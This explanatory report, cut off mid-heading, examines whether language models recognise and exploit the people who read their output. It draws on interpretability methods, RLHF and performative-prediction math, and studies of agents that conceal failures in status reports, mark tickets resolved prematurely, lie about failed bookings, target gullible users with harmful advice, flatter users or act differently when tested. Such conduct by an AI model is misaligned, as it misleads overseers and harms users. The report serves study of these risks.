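# How a language model could recognise and exploit the fact that people read its output, and what interpretability would need to show

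## From generated text to a human reader: the question and its terms

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants, coding tools and automated agents combine such a network with ordinary software that displays its output on a screen. That output can inform, flatter, persuade or mislead readers, and researchers know much less about what causes these effects than about the effects themselves. Does anything inside the network register that a person will read the text? If so, does the network choose its words for their effect on that person, or did training leave it with a way of writing that happens to have the effect? Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside neural networks, has tools that bear on these questions, though the answers depend a good deal on what "register" and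 "choose" mean.

### The output channel

Suppose a company uses an agent (here, a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools) to move customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. One of the checks after the move fails. An engineer wrote the agent's instructions, which end by asking for a short status report to the engineering manager. The report opens: "The migration is on track, with a few minor items left to tidy up."

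The network generated that sentence one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Its input was the instructions, the log of the night's work and the report so far, all split into tokens. The network computed a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turned the scores into probabilities. After "with a few", for example, "minor" might have had a probability of 0.5 and "unresolved" 0.05. A separate routine then drew one token at random according to those probabilities. (An engineer can make unlikely tokens more or less common in the draw by changing a setting called the temperature.) The routine added the token to the input and ran the network again, repeating these steps until it drew the special token that marks the end of the text.

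At that point the report is a string of characters in a server's memory, and nobody has seen it. A program strips out any working notes and any commands meant for tools. A filter may scan what remains and block it. The application saves the text to a database, and another program pastes it into an email. A second language model may shorten it on the way. At eight in the morning the manager's phone displays the first line. The manager may read only that line, open the full report or delete the message. In *The System Model and the User Model*, an essay on interface design, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) remark that developers can easily pipe text into a web page, the messaging service Slack or a voice system because it is so simple to work with.

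The *output channel* is the software and people between the generated text and the person who finally reads it. That person is the *reader*, who may not be the one who wrote the prompt. Here the engineer wrote the prompt and the manager reads the result.

The network does not control whether anyone displays its text, to whom, in what form or when. The probabilities it computes depend only on its input and its weights, the numerical settings that training fixed. Any information it has about its readers, or about how its text reaches them, must therefore be in the weights, because training put it there, or in the current context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and any files that software has fetched. A reply from the manager can affect the network's output only after a program has added it to the context of a later run. The network's information could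 therefore be accurate for its readers in general but quite wrong for the current one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, point out that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users through a public interface. The computation behind a given reply can be the same in both cases.

### What it would mean to recognise a reader

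In this report, a model *recognises* a reader if it has an internal state that tracks, across different surface cues, whether a reader is present, and uses that state when producing its output.

The clause about surface cues rules out mere word detection. Some state inside the network surely responds to the word "manager", but that word also occurs in "package manager", which is software. A state that tracks readers should be present when the instructions mention the engineering manager, and also when the context contains only an email header or a note in German saying that a colleague will read the log. It should be absent when the output goes to a parser that extracts one number, even if the prompt is polite. The clause about use is needed because a network can carry information that does not affect what it writes, a problem discussed below with the measurement tools. The definition does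 not require awareness or experience.

### What it would mean to exploit one

"Exploit" needs a more careful definition, because in ordinary speech it implies wrongdoing. We can start from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a formal, counterfactual definition of an agent. An agent is a system that would have adapted its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock blocking a pipe also affects the world, by reducing the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

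Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse steps left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, stepping left now has the 0.70 chance, and a mouse that has had enough trials to discover the change will step left to land on the right. Kenton and colleagues also describe a control in which the mouse's step has no effect on where it lands. The mouse's rule for stepping should then no longer respond to the location of the cheese. If it still does, the mouse was not adapting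 its steps for the sake of their effect on its position.

The same test applies to text, where the policy is how the system writes in a given situation and the ice is how readers react. Suppose managers, who now stop a project when they get bad news, sent help instead, and the system could find this out. A system *exploits* the fact that people read its output if it would then write differently, and if the difference disappears once the text no longer reaches anyone.

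Kenton and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether it includes the process that created it. They consider a thermostat wired to a heater that somebody has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as one. They say the same of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The training process adapts, but the frozen policy generally does not. On this view, a reassuring report could result from exploitation by the training process even if nothing in the deployed network counts as exploitation.

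The line is less clear for language models, because they adapt to what is in the prompt, so MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and place language models high on the scale. If we leave the weights unchanged and add a sentence to the prompt saying that this manager distrusts any report without a list of open problems, the report will very likely change. But a model that merely follows instructions would also pass this test, since describing what the manager likes is close to telling the model to provide it. The counterfactual test is therefore too easy to pass when applied to prompts, and its results mean nothing without the control with the disconnected reader.

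In another example from Kenton and colleagues, which resembles the output channel, a human can override the agent's decision before it takes effect, and the agent cannot see when deciding whether this will happen. The best policy still depends on how the overriding generally works. Similarly, a network that has no access to what happens to a particular report could still follow a policy that fits the filters and readers its reports usually reach.

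Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what their method counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose training rewarded managers' ratings, but the analyst leaves the ratings out of the diagram. Reassuring the manager will then look like the goal, when it was only a means to a good rating.

The definition also leaves out intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate test for it. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway,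 so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

For the status report, the test supposes that a candid version would certainly reassure the manager just as much as the cheerful one. Reassurance was the report's purpose if candour then becomes an equally good choice, but a side effect if the cheerful version is still better, say because training favoured cheerful prose for its own sake. The test is awkward to apply because it depends on what is "good for the agent". Ward and colleagues give a version that relies on behaviour alone, but they prove it equivalent to the original only for agents that are robustly optimal, meaning that they keep choosing well as circumstances change. Few people would describe a language model as robustly optimal without listing many exceptions.

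Neither definition mentions harm, which is a separate question. A tutor who leaves out a proof because the class would not follow it chooses words for their effect on an audience, and the class is better off. The status report harms the company only if the failed check mattered.

### Four explanations of one report

Agents do write reports like the one in the example. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in fault, such as a broken file-reading tool or a nonexistent document. The instructions did not encourage dishonesty. When Kimi-K2 could not open the file that contained the answer, it answered anyway without mentioning the failure in 97.5 per cent of cases. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate on that task, 27.5 per cent. The models date from 2025, but the criterion for deception still applies. Guo and colleagues use a function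 Φ to score both the final report R and the complete record of the agent's actions τ against the goal g. They count deception whenever Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), that is, whenever the report looks like success and the record is a failure. They describe such an agent as exploiting the user's limited view, but their formula has no term for a reader, so its result would be the same if nobody opened the report.

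At least four different processes could lie behind the gap between report and record.

The simplest is a *learned habit*. Training favoured text that affects readers in a certain way, and the network now produces such text without representing any reader. It writes "a few minor items" after "on track" much as it writes "Kind regards" before a name. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users of AI agents described online, includes a case that may well be of this kind. The owners of a customer-support agent measured it on how fast it resolved tickets, and it came to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix. The study puts 127 of its 6,623 failures, or 1.9 per cent, in the category of apparent success without the substance. That figure is a share of complaints, so it is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

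*Audience adaptation* requires more of the network. It needs a *reader model*, meaning internal states that encode the reader's traits, beliefs, aims or likely reactions, and it uses this model to fit the text to the reader as a human author would. In the example, the network represents the manager as busy and not much interested in database internals, so it puts the summary first and omits the error codes, along with the failed check. The manager is reassured because the report is written for someone who does not want detail.

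In *context-triggered behaviour*, the network represents its *deployment context*, the circumstances in which it is running, and this representation switches it between behaviours learned in training. The manager plays little part. Given the same log, the network writes smooth corporate prose when it runs as a nightly job inside a company, but a scrupulous list of everything that went wrong when the setting resembles a safety test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could act as such a switch.

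The last of the four is *choice by predicted effect*. The network produces a soothing account because it predicts that this would let the migration go on, whereas a frank account would lead the manager to ask questions and halt it. This is the only one in which the deployed network itself, and not just the process that trained it, exploits the reader in the full sense given above.

One network could do several of these things, even within a sentence, and some of them share parts. Predicting a manager's reaction requires a reader model, so evidence of a reader model fits both audience adaptation and choice by predicted effect. Changes in behaviour under different conditions don't by themselves show which of these things a network is doing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, built 1,532 pairs of tasks with the same facts, files and tools. One version of each pair adds a single element: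 pressure, an incentive, a conflict of goals or an opportunity, such as a note that the system checks only whether the attachments are complete. They ran nine recent models on both versions and had another model, Claude Fable 5, judge the results; on a sample of 100, its verdicts agreed with human annotators' 97 per cent of the time. In tasks that required reporting the results of tools, GPT 5.6-Sol's deception rate rose from 2.2 to 36.8 per cent. In long tasks with several stages, the average rise across the nine models was nearly 56 percentage points.

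This is strong evidence that a model's reports depend on the circumstances described in the prompt, but weak evidence about the mechanism. For example, an editor's warning that a missed deadline will mean replacement could lead the model, out of habit, to write as people under threat tend to write. The model could also use the warning to infer that the reader is impatient, to identify the kind of deployment it is in, or to predict the bad consequences of honesty. All four explanations predict a rise, so separating them requires an experiment that varies the reader, the context and the consequences independently, along with some way of looking inside the network.

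### Looking inside

Viégas and Wattenberg made an early case for examining a network's models of its user and of itself. Their 2023 essay proposed that chatbots should have a dashboard, as cars do, displaying the state of both, which they called the "User Model" and the "System Model". Their best illustration comes from Portuguese, in which a speaker often has to pick a grammatical gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms for a user who wanted help with clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when the user mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that a gender feature inside the network had changed its value. They conceded that any system with good enough statistics of Portuguese would make the same switch, so a learned habit could also explain it.

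At the time, Viégas and Wattenberg had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system. Their *Dashboards for AI* (2025) cites work, some of it from their own laboratory, in which researchers read such features and used them to control output. In a conference talk, *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas described a working display of a chatbot's user model and a first study of people who used it. The reader model defined above is somewhat broader than their User Model because it also covers a manager who reads the output but never typed anything to the system. A *self-model* consists of internal states that encode what the model is, which text it wrote or how it tends to behave. Viégas and Wattenberg avoided that term because it suggests consciousness, which this report does not mean to imply.

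Whether a network contains any of this is a question about its *activations*, the vectors of numbers that it computes while it processes text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the standard picture. At each token a running vector, the *residual stream*, passes through the layers of the network. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it, so that

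h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part mostly moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms it at each position. A *feature* is a property encoded in the activations, often as a direction in the space of possible vectors. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Researchers look for directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

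There are two common ways to find such a direction. To train a *linear probe*, researchers first choose a property, such as whether a person or only a program will read the output. They collect activations from many runs of each kind and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, doesn't require choosing a property in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. Its training minimises the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on how active the entries are. A person or another model then labels each entry by examining the texts that activate it. Entries can duplicate one another, and a specific entry can absorb cases that belong to a more general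 one, so an SAE with no entry for "human reader" would not prove that the network lacks such a feature.

Neither method shows that the model uses the information that the method finds. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for caution with probes. The probe may have picked up something else that correlates with the property, such as the greetings that appear in text meant for people. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. And a sufficiently flexible probe can find patterns in noise. To guard against this last problem, researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. This helps to establish that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

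To test whether a model uses information about its reader, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction v to the activations as the model writes, so that h becomes h + αv, and see whether the text changes. Often v is the difference between the average activations in two sets of runs, here those with a human reader and those without. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. For example, researchers could copy the state from a run in which the manager will read the report into a run in which a script will, and see whether the report then omits the failed check. They can also erase the direction that a probe found by subtracting from h the part that lies along it. If the report then changes, the erased information probably mattered, provided the operation did not damage anything else. If the report stays the same,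 the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold another copy of the information elsewhere.

Steering also has weaknesses. A direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another, and steering along it can disturb several features at once or produce the expected behaviour by a route the network would never take on its own. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism. For the status report, a good probe and a clean intervention on the presence of a reader could together establish recognition at most. To show exploitation, an experimenter would have to locate the network's prediction of how the manager will react, change only that, and find that the report's wording changes as a result.

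## How training can reward effects on readers

If a network writes reassuring reports when nothing in the prompt asks for reassurance, the tendency must have come from training. Developers train a language model in several stages and measure success differently in each. Only some of these measures are based on what people think of the model's text.

### Predicting a fixed corpus

Training starts with a very large body of text, the corpus, which the developer has gathered beforehand. The network receives the opening of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The quantity that it reduces is the *loss*,

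L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(next token | preceding tokens)],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the corpus.

This formula includes no text generated by the model. The preceding tokens and the correct next token both come from the corpus. Two networks that assign the correct token the same probability have the same loss, even if one network's output would please readers and the other's would anger them.

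Readers still influence training indirectly, because the people who wrote the corpus had readers in mind. An engineer describes a failed check differently to a colleague than to a manager, so a network that can infer the audience from an email header will predict the wording better. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that people's writing depends so much on their surroundings that a sufficiently good predictor must model the world around an author as well as the author. The corpus also includes sales letters, campaign speeches and phishing emails. To predict the next line of a phishing email, a network has to reproduce choices that a swindler made for their effect on the victim. Next-token prediction can therefore teach a network to adapt text to its audience, and even to imitate writers who choose words for their predicted effect, without rewarding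 any effect that the network's own text had on anyone.

### Rewarding a rater's reaction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does reward such effects. The model writes replies to a set of prompts, and paid raters score them or say which of two they prefer. Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them, and use its scores instead. (The approval that counts is then a network's estimate of a rater's approval, and a model can learn to please the estimate, a case discussed below.) Training looks for the policy π that maximises

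J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over replies sampled from π, and it grows as π moves away from π_ref. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

This objective has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

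where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives J(π) = E[β log Z(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the best policy. It takes the old model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

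Suppose that after the failed migration the old model would write either a candid report or a cheerful one, with equal probability. Six raters in ten approve of the candid report and eight in ten approve of the cheerful one, so the rewards are 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the cheerful report become exp(8)/exp(6) = exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. The new model therefore writes the candid report only about 12 per cent of the time, even though most raters approved of it. That share would be about 45 per cent with β = 1 and 2 per cent with β = 0.05.

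This calculation does not require the network to represent a reader. The raters' reactions determined the rewards, and the rewards determined the probabilities. The network may have learned only a habit, in which "a few minor items" became a more probable continuation. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the training process adapted to readers, but the frozen network does not have to adapt to them.

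The reward can also depend on the prompt. Suppose half the prompts mention a manager who wants to hear bad news first, and the raters reverse their scores for these prompts. The best policy is then 88 per cent candid for those prompts and 12 per cent candid for the rest, so the network has to respond to something in the prompt. It could rely on a single phrase if every such prompt contained it. If the prompts described many kinds of manager in many ways, an internal state that tracked what the manager wanted would probably take less of the network's capacity than a long list of phrases. RLHF thus makes a reader model useful to the extent that different readers reward different text and the prompt reveals who is reading.

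The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. It implies that such training could not make the model produce a reply to which the original model gave zero probability. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a KL penalty can work much like a prompt, selecting from what the original model could already produce, though they are unsure how well this describes RLHF in practice.

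### Data that the model has changed

Developers also collect data after they release a model, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the length of conversations and whether people come back. The model's output therefore affects the data they will train it on next.

This situation got its standard mathematical form from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default likelier. Predictions can also defeat themselves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a route that becomes congested because so many drivers heed a prediction that it will be the fastest. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. In place of a fixed distribution of data D, they use a distribution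 D(θ) that depends on the deployed model. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The weights appear twice in this formula, so there are two ways to reduce the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate them by writing φ for the model currently in use:

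PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A new model can reduce Risk(θ, D(φ)) by predicting the present data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*. It can also reduce the part in square brackets by changing the data into something easier to predict, which they call *steering*.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same model works for a project that either meets or misses its deadline. Let X be +1 for a well-staffed project and −1 for an understaffed one. The model predicts that the probability of success is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where εθX is the effect of publishing the prediction, perhaps through morale. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A model fitted to data from before any predictions were published has θ = 0.2, so it predicts a 70 per cent chance of success for well-staffed projects. Publishing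 that prediction raises the true probability to 74 per cent. If the developer keeps retraining on new data, θ rises to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually settles at 0.25. The model then predicts 75 per cent, and 75 per cent of well-staffed projects succeed.

Such a model is *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged. But it does not have the lowest performative risk. A model with θ = 1/3 forecasts an 83 per cent chance of success for well-staffed projects, of which only 77 per cent succeed. It is a worse forecaster in the ordinary sense, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because its exaggerated forecasts push success rates further from 50 per cent, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

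Ordinary retraining never finds the exaggerating model, because it fits the latest data as given and doesn't compare the data that different models would bring about. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss is suitably curved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The losses of large neural networks aren't curved in this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but there is still a difference between fitting the latest data and choosing a model partly for the data it would bring about. A developer can therefore retrain a predictor on fresh data many times without selecting for steering.

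Accurate predictions can still influence the outcomes they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the real outcomes, which roughly means that no practical test can tell the two apart.

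### Hidden incentives

Seemingly minor details of the training procedure can affect whether training selects for steering. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system learns as if the behaviour would not help. They built two small "unit tests" to see which algorithms leave such incentives hidden.

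In one test, the system predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the system guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance at the next step, and the system can predict it perfectly. That guess raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to at least 1.25. Krueger and colleagues wanted the system not to accept this larger error in order to predict better later. A system trained by gradient descent alone did not accept it, because reducing the current error only moves the guess towards zero.

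Adding population-based training, a method for tuning the settings of a learning algorithm, changed the result. The method trains many copies of a system in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to guess above 0.5 has smaller errors later, so the method keeps and copies it. With large populations, the systems often ended up making the bad guess, although nobody had changed the measure of performance.

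In the other test, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that uses no population, also produced cooperation in three of five runs. The Q-learning system mostly repeated its last move, so in its data cooperation usually followed cooperation and therefore appeared to bring a higher reward.

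Krueger and colleagues rotated the systems through copies of the environment, so that each one faced the results of another's choices. This remedy, which they call context swapping, worked well in both tests. It failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in systems that predicted users' clicks with more than 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that a weak system may pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

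These are toy systems, but developers of language models do something similar to population-based training if they release several versions, compare how users respond and keep the most successful. Even if the method used to train each version doesn't account for its later effects on users, those effects influence which version the developers keep.

### Would a pure predictor steer its readers?

A model trained only to predict, on a corpus it never influenced, may still have readers who act on its predictions. Much of the argument about whether it would then choose predictions for their effects goes back to "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a 2019 story by the researcher Abram Demski about a prediction machine and the self-fulfilling prophecies it might make. *Predictors as Agents* describes a similar case, in which a system learns to predict the video feed from an AI laboratory. If the researchers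 there consult it about their plans, its predictions change what the camera will show.

A predictor trained for accuracy could be rewarded for influencing its readers. Suppose a manager reads a forecast of whether a migration will be completed. If the forecast is 95 per cent, the manager leaves the migration alone, and 95 per cent of such migrations are completed. If it is 60 per cent, the manager intervenes, and 60 per cent are completed. Each forecast matches the completion rate it produces. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that at least one such self-consistent forecast exists whenever outcomes respond continuously to forecasts.) But the average log loss is lower for the 95 per cent forecast, at about 0.20, than for the 60 per cent forecast, at about 0.67. A predictor that minimised its loss and took its own influence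 into account would therefore forecast 95 per cent, and the manager would not intervene.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a prediction machine would not do this by default, and offered a prize for a good counterargument. The machine's model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that object like any other. It would know about itself only by observation, as an aspiring neuroscientist knows about their own brain. It also could not use its own answer as an input, because it would not have the answer until it had finished computing.

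Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple networks. Instead of storing its prediction method twice, once to use it and once to describe the machine in its model of the world, a network would be simpler if it shared one copy, which would tie the description to its own output. John_Maxwell objected that training data usually contain nothing about the network, so there would be no second copy to merge. On timing, Demski answered that a network whose output follows regular patterns could roughly anticipate its prediction before finishing it.

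The crux, which Lukas Finnveden identified, seems to be whether a system's predictions affect the data that will later score it. If they do, networks that happen to find self-fulfilling predictions score better, and training selects them whether or not anybody intended it. Finnveden agreed that a system probably would not favour self-fulfilling predictions if it could not affect its training data and nobody changed its weights afterwards.

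Demski also described how a self-fulfilling prediction can arise when neither the learning algorithm nor the person using it is searching for one. Someone often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do whatever it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine settles on the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still.

Hubinger and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with language models in mind. They agree that training on historical text gives a model no incentive to account for the effects of its own predictions. But it gives no incentive to ignore them either, because the corpus contains no cases in which the model's prediction should have changed the world and did not. How a model answers a question about a future that its answer could influence therefore depends on how it generalises, and the corpus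 contains examples of people reasoning about how forecasts affect events. They add that people will often refuse to act on a prediction that looks catastrophic. A model that searched for predictable futures would thus have to find ones that seem good to the people reading the prediction, and so would be choosing its output by predicted effect in the full sense.

One proposed remedy is to ask the model about a world in which nobody sees its predictions. But people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something odd is happening in that world, such as interference by a deceptive AI.

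The sceptics have the stronger argument when a model is trained once on old text. The loss gives no advantage to steering readers, so anyone who expects steering has to guess how the model will generalise. The sceptics' argument is much weaker when developers keep retraining a model on data it has influenced, especially if they choose between versions by results.

### Training on simulated users

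When reinforcement learning uses users' own feedback, the reward is the reader's reaction. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on the reactions of simulated users. In most of the settings, another copy of Llama played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers updated the model using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

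One of their settings closely resembles the status report. A user wants to book a flight or a restaurant table, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried to book, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

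In another setting, users talked about personal problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit. The other users rewarded sound advice. A short profile contained a clue to the difference, for instance by describing someone as easily convinced by the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The formula for the best policy predicts this result when readers differ in what they reward and the prompt reveals the difference.

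A model can learn to target certain users for harm by associating a detail such as a favourite colour with a type of reply, without representing anyone's weaknesses. In a further experiment, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues replaced the hints about character with favourite colours, red for the gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target people who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible people. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. The earlier targeting therefore does not establish that the model had learned to recognise gullible people.

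In another variation, both groups of users opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. The model must have responded to something in the users' answers, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether it detected a person's susceptibility or just a turn of phrase.

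Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always defended harmful advice as being for the user's own good. It sometimes gave the correct reason for treating gameable users differently, although nobody had trained it to explain this. That is some evidence for a reader model, but the researchers are cautious about it because written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the reply.

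Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce harmful replies to users with personal problems, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the model only stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

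These experiments used artificial users and a booking tool that always failed. The model is small by current standards, although the researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The results show what such training can produce, but not how often commercial training produces it. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to target than users. A model generally has no information about who will rate it, so it can learn only what works on raters as a group.

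### What real people reward

The researchers designed the gameable users to reward bad advice. Later studies have looked at whether real people reward *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should not.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's reply. In the other, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. Affirmed participants became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the replies about 9 per cent higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would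 therefore reward it for affirming users.

A later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), compared GPT-5.4-mini without instructions about accuracy or sycophancy to versions told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers, the accurate version still ended up with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the uninstructed version and 9 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, they rated the strongly sycophantic version higher for respect, at an average of 4.47 out of 5, than the accurate one, at 3.66.

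However, participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users most of the time. Extra flattery may therefore do little to raise a model's ratings once the model is agreeable enough. Naveed and Fain could not determine whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the accurate version expressed it.

Public datasets of human preferences are closer to training data than ratings from an experiment are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each reply was in three of these datasets. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in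 Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries.

Many of these preferences were for agreement with users who were right. The datasets differed most where users were wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while raters in Community Alignment leaned the other way by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters generally like flattery. Whether they do depends on who the raters are, what they read and what the developer asks them to judge.

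A weak preference among raters can have a strong effect on a model. Developers commonly fit a reward model so that the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. Leaving out ties, the odds in HH-RLHF are 35.5 to 24.9, which gives a reward difference of about 0.35. Suppose two replies differ only in how agreeable they are, and the old model is equally likely to write either. If β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the old model, is 0.1, the best policy turns the raters' 59 to 41 preference into a split of about 97 to 3. If β is 1, the split stays at 59 to 41. Real replies differ in many other ways and training seldom reaches the optimum, so the calculation shows only that the size of a bias in the data is a poor guide to its size in the model.

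Developers also use language models as judges to grade replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasised these values or played them down. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the criteria that emphasised them than with those that played them down.

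The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured at deployment required no further training. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. These models evidently respond to information about the reader in the context. They may do so through internal assumptions about that person, discussed below, or by reacting to something more like an incidental detail, such as a favourite colour.

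## What models can infer about where their output goes

A user profile placed directly before the question gives the model unusually clear information about the reader. Most contexts contain nothing this clear, and many don't indicate whether anyone will read the output at all. The model then has only indirect cues and whatever it learned in training about the settings where those cues tend to occur.

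### Cues in the context

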